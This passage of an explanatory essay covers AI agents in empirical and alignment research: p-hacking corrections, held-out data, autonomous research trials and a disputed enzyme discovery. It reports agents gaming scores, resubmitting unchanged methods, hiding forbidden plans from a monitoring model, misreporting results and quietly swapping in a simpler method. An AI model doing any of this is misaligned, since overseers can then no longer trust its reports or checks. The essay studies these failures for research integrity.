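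Journals have usually asked for a few robustness checks rather than a log. The blog post *editorial screening when science is cheap*, dyb's summary of one economic model, estimates that agents make searching for a specification about 170 times cheaper. Editors would then need roughly 7,000 checks per paper instead of 50 to keep out the same share of false findings. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but an increase is plausible because an agent that can search for a favourable result can also search for one that passes the checks.

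Readers also cannot rely on what the agent writes about its own restraint. In one test by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis that gave a significant result.

### Running the agent again

That figure comes from a method in which a researcher erases an agent's memory and makes it repeat the study, which can't be done with people. Gunsilius and colleagues propose the following steps.

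1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value, p.
2. A program draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each.
3. The program sorts the samples into those where the analysis gives a p-value of p or lower and those where it gives a higher one.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original instructions, does the whole study on samples from both groups, and the researcher records how often it chooses the same analysis.

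If the agent chooses the analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable samples and a₀ of the others, the corrected p-value is:

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Suppose the agent in the invented case reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples and 25% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.07. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the value would stay at 0.03.

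In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%. It is most useful when the agent works from a fairly narrow question, because an agent told to find "something interesting" may never choose the same analysis twice. The method needs a large dataset with independent observations, many paid runs, and an agent that accurately describes what it did. The team's 240 trials are probably too few for this method.

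The correction covers only the agent's choices. If someone on the team reads the first result, changes the request and runs the agent again, that person has done some of the selecting, and nobody can repeat the experiment with that person unaware of the first result.

### Data the agent has not seen

Held-out data protects against selection by both people and agents. The team sets aside part of the data, lets the agent search the rest, and then tests the single best finding on the unseen part. If an agent finds something significant in 88% of datasets with no real effect, its best finding would pass this second test only about 5% of the time.

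In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) describes a workflow in which agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, with a final evaluation after the search ends. Shin reports that not all of the agents' improvements held up in that evaluation, even though the search followed a fixed and recorded procedure.

Splitting a small dataset lowers the chance of detecting a real difference. If the true rates of false reports were 20% and 10%, a test on all 240 trials would find a significant difference about 58% of the time, but a test on half of them would find one only about 33% of the time. The invented team can run new trials instead, which most social scientists can't do.

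The held-out data can also be used only once, because if the finding fails and the agent tries another analysis, the team is again choosing the best of several tests. With published data, the answer may already be in the model's training set. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, therefore require that a forecasting study use no data from that set. In early tests, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled the published findings on red cards and never analysed the dataset.

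Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher who uses a model to label data can adjust the prompt, the settings or the output format until the desired result appears. They propose preregistering the whole procedure for a model that doesn't exist yet, which provides a fresh test because the researcher can't tune the prompt to that model's quirks beforehand.

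The invented team could register its grading prompt, its 240 logs and its z-test, then rerun the grading when the next model comes out. It should name the developer and the kind of model in advance, so that it can't choose among several releases. If the fall from 24 to 12 depended on how the old grader graded a few unclear answers, the fall may well disappear in the rerun.

Switching to a new grader model won't remove a bias written into the prompt. If the prompt says to count "everything looks fine" as honest, any competent model will follow it, and an agent that has only become vaguer will look more honest whichever model grades it. Before registering the prompt, the team should show it and ten borderline answers to someone with no stake in whether the training worked, and ask how that person would grade the answers.

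## Agents that run the whole research cycle

In every procedure so far, someone on the invented team looks at the result of each step before the next begins. The team could instead give an agent the question, a budget and a deadline, and read only the finished paper. In recent tests, agents that worked this way did nearly all the practical work but failed when they had to judge for themselves whether the research was good. They did much better when a program scored each attempt.

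### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

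Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing hardware. They could search the web, start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice specific to either question.

The agents searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. The alarm paper's reviewer said it committed a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found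 that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a good paper needs | Both agents relied mainly on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment |
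| Not starting again | The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, with more than 100 hours left |
| Poor use of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers broke the page limit, and the traits agent settled on a method after 5 hours although it had planned to explore for 42 |

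The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered serious, such as the hand-picked traits. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated both as similarly important. As in the self-critique experiments, detecting a fault did not ensure that it was fixed. The agents also gave too much weight to a lenient external AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

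As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally good. The results therefore don't establish that the reviewing agent was a good judge that the research agents ignored.

Dishonesty was not the problem either, although seven of the 11 collaborators had expected selective reporting. In the logs, the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

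To check whether the model or its software had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent did better at finding data, choosing a real dataset whose data had changed naturally. But it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It used its budget badly in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

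The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. One reviewer was also on the team that ran the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The study did not compare the agents with people working under the same conditions; the original researchers had months. The agents fell well short of a strong conference paper, but a person with six days might have too. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

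### Flaws that the models did not notice

In an earlier study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) attempted four research projects with models from 2025. They built a chain of six agents that proposed an idea, turned it into hypotheses, planned the experiments, judged the results, revised the plan and outlined a paper. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three projects failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's safety training) can fail. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

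One failed project tried to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method for planning ahead. Its hypothesis was too simple to support any conclusion, and the models did not identify this flaw even when they reflected on the hypothesis. They also ran the experiment with only one random seed, or starting condition, so nobody could have told a real effect from luck. When the training run hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the coding agent replaced the planning method with a simpler algorithm, which was more likely to finish but no longer tested the idea.

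Other flaws also got past the agents:

- A plan assumed that a system called Dreamer could learn from a fixed dataset, although Dreamer has to learn by interacting with its environment.
- The agents went on to test a hypothesis when the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, had scored 95% below its established level.
- Even in the successful project, the agents did not flag useless output until a person stepped in.

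Some of these failures spread because the evaluating agent read summaries written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. If a failed run is summarized as a success, every later step that relies on the summary starts from the same mistake. Trehan and Chopra therefore recommend checking results against the raw data. The invented team can easily do this by giving its critic the logs and withholding the agent's summaries.

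The project that succeeded was also less autonomous than its conference submission form suggests. People chose the ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the source papers for their opinions, and they stopped most of the failed experiments themselves. They also edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, toning down exaggerated claims in the second. The form rated the writing as at least 95% AI and described the human role as a final check and minor copy-editing.

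The agents in this study tended to declare success too early, whereas the Opus 4.8 agents obscured their results with too many caveats. The difference may reflect newer models or stricter instructions. The Opus 4.8 agents were more cautious but still designed weak experiments.

### Research with a score

Agents have done much better at training other models to behave well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated the same cycle:

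1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it can't change once the results are in.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and disqualifies the method if the model has become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

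The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that another benchmark existed.

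The best-scoring method scored better than the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They reduced misbehaviour in almost all the longer conversations simulated by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

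Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. This was a severe handicap because a human idea that improved four benchmarks but not the fifth scored zero, while an agent with the same result could see which benchmark was the problem and try again. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

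The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The hidden benchmark shows the improvement over the untrained model was real, but the comparison with people used the scores the agents had been trying to raise. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search quickly through many methods, but only weak evidence that they have better ideas than researchers.

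In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is less reliable because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit.

Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data or hid a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. The agents and the monitor both ran on Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher.

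### What the failed projects lacked

The model doesn't explain the difference between the Anthropic study and the two rejected papers, because both used Opus 4.8. The tasks differed in several ways:

| | Rejected papers | Anthropic's training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what to measure | The agent | People, who chose and tested the benchmarks |
| Feedback on an attempt | Written reviews with many complaints | A number for each benchmark |
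| Cost of trying something else | A new experiment designed from scratch | About 30 minutes of training |
| Final test | The original researchers' judgment | A hidden benchmark and simulated conversations |

When an agent's work is scored, it doesn't need good judgment to abandon a bad method, because the score stays low. It can also find out within the hour whether a new method is better. The alarm agent, by contrast, had to decide whether six failed experiments meant that the problem was impossible, that the experiments were too small, or that it needed a seventh idea. It could learn from the reviews that the paper was weak, but not which of these explanations was true.

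The two studies also set different standards. A training method only had to work, so it could closely follow published research. In the sycophancy task, 98% of the methods were variants of one approach based on a 2023 paper, and a conference reviewer might have rejected many of them as unoriginal. Some of the agents' success therefore comes from an easier goal as well as better feedback.

Mathematics provides a harder example, since a proof can be both original and checkable. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function (points where it equals zero) lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%.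 It generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 helper agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and Lean checked a formal version. Proofs of this kind are also easy to compare, because a proof that covers a larger share of the zeros is stronger.

In all these successes, people had already done much of the difficult work by choosing a problem and a reliable way to recognise progress. Even a score can mislead if it is too narrow. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve results on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks.

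Without a reliable test, a wrong answer may look like a success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents could produce convincing safety research with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The rejected papers avoided this problem because their reviewers had spent months on the same questions, but a team has no such reviewer when it gives an agent a question the team has never studied.

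The invented team could safely give an agent one part of its project, the search for a training method that reduces false reports. It would first have to choose a score that an agent can't raise by making the model go silent. One option is to combine the share of tool failures that the model plainly admits with the share of tool successes that it reports correctly. Suppose the model starts at 60% and 80%:

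| Method | Failures admitted | Successes reported correctly | Gaps closed | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 88% | 60% and 40% | 50% | 49% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% |

An ordinary average can't distinguish the two methods, but the geometric mean rules out B because B does nothing for successful tools. The team should also hide one kind of failure, such as a search that returns nothing, from the agent until the end. As with the team's verdict rule, a person or a short program should apply the score.

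The score would not show why the original false reports fell from 24 to 12. Someone would still have to think of rival hypotheses and decide which observations would distinguish between them, and the agents in the rejected papers did this kind of work badly.

### How new and how independent?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. According to the technical account, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, the researchers chose to study reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents then searched for unusual examples in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

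One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA units in viruses that infect bacteria. The row sits beside the gene for such an enzyme and a second, unfamiliar gene. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing the results. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*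 reports that he told CNN Claude's result was "essentially the same finding".

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

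Both sides could be right about novelty, because a system can be missing from the literature but already known to a group that hasn't published it. This happened with the gene-transfer mechanism that Co-Scientist proposed. Part of ART was already in the literature. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on one of these viruses had identified the enzyme and suggested an associated RNA. According to Anthropic's study, that paper did not describe the repeats or the second gene. It is therefore fair to call the combination new to the published literature, but "novel" does not fit the enzyme itself or what Mestre says his group already knew.

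It is harder to judge whether Claude found the repeats independently. The session records show the agent finding them by reading the DNA directly. Infobae also describes a test in which Anthropic gave seven of its models the same sequences. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. This makes it plausible that Claude needed no hint from Mestre, but it doesn't rule out a hint, because all seven models came from Anthropic. A better test would give the sequences to another company's model that had no access to the Copenhagen group's conversations. If that model noticed the repeats just as often, Mestre's material would not be needed to explain this step.

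"Autonomously" also needs qualification, since people chose the enzyme family and ran the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that the system could be a new gene-editing mechanism, but he called the finding "preliminary" in a speech to the UN Security Council, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

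The hypothetical team could easily make similar claims if its agent finds a good training method. Announcing that "Our agent discovered how to make AI honest" would leave out who chose the problem and the score, how many methods the agent tried, and how far the team searched for earlier work. The team should include all of these in its announcement and explain that "new" means only that the search found no earlier publication. It should also keep the prompts and session logs in case another group claims to have had the idea first.
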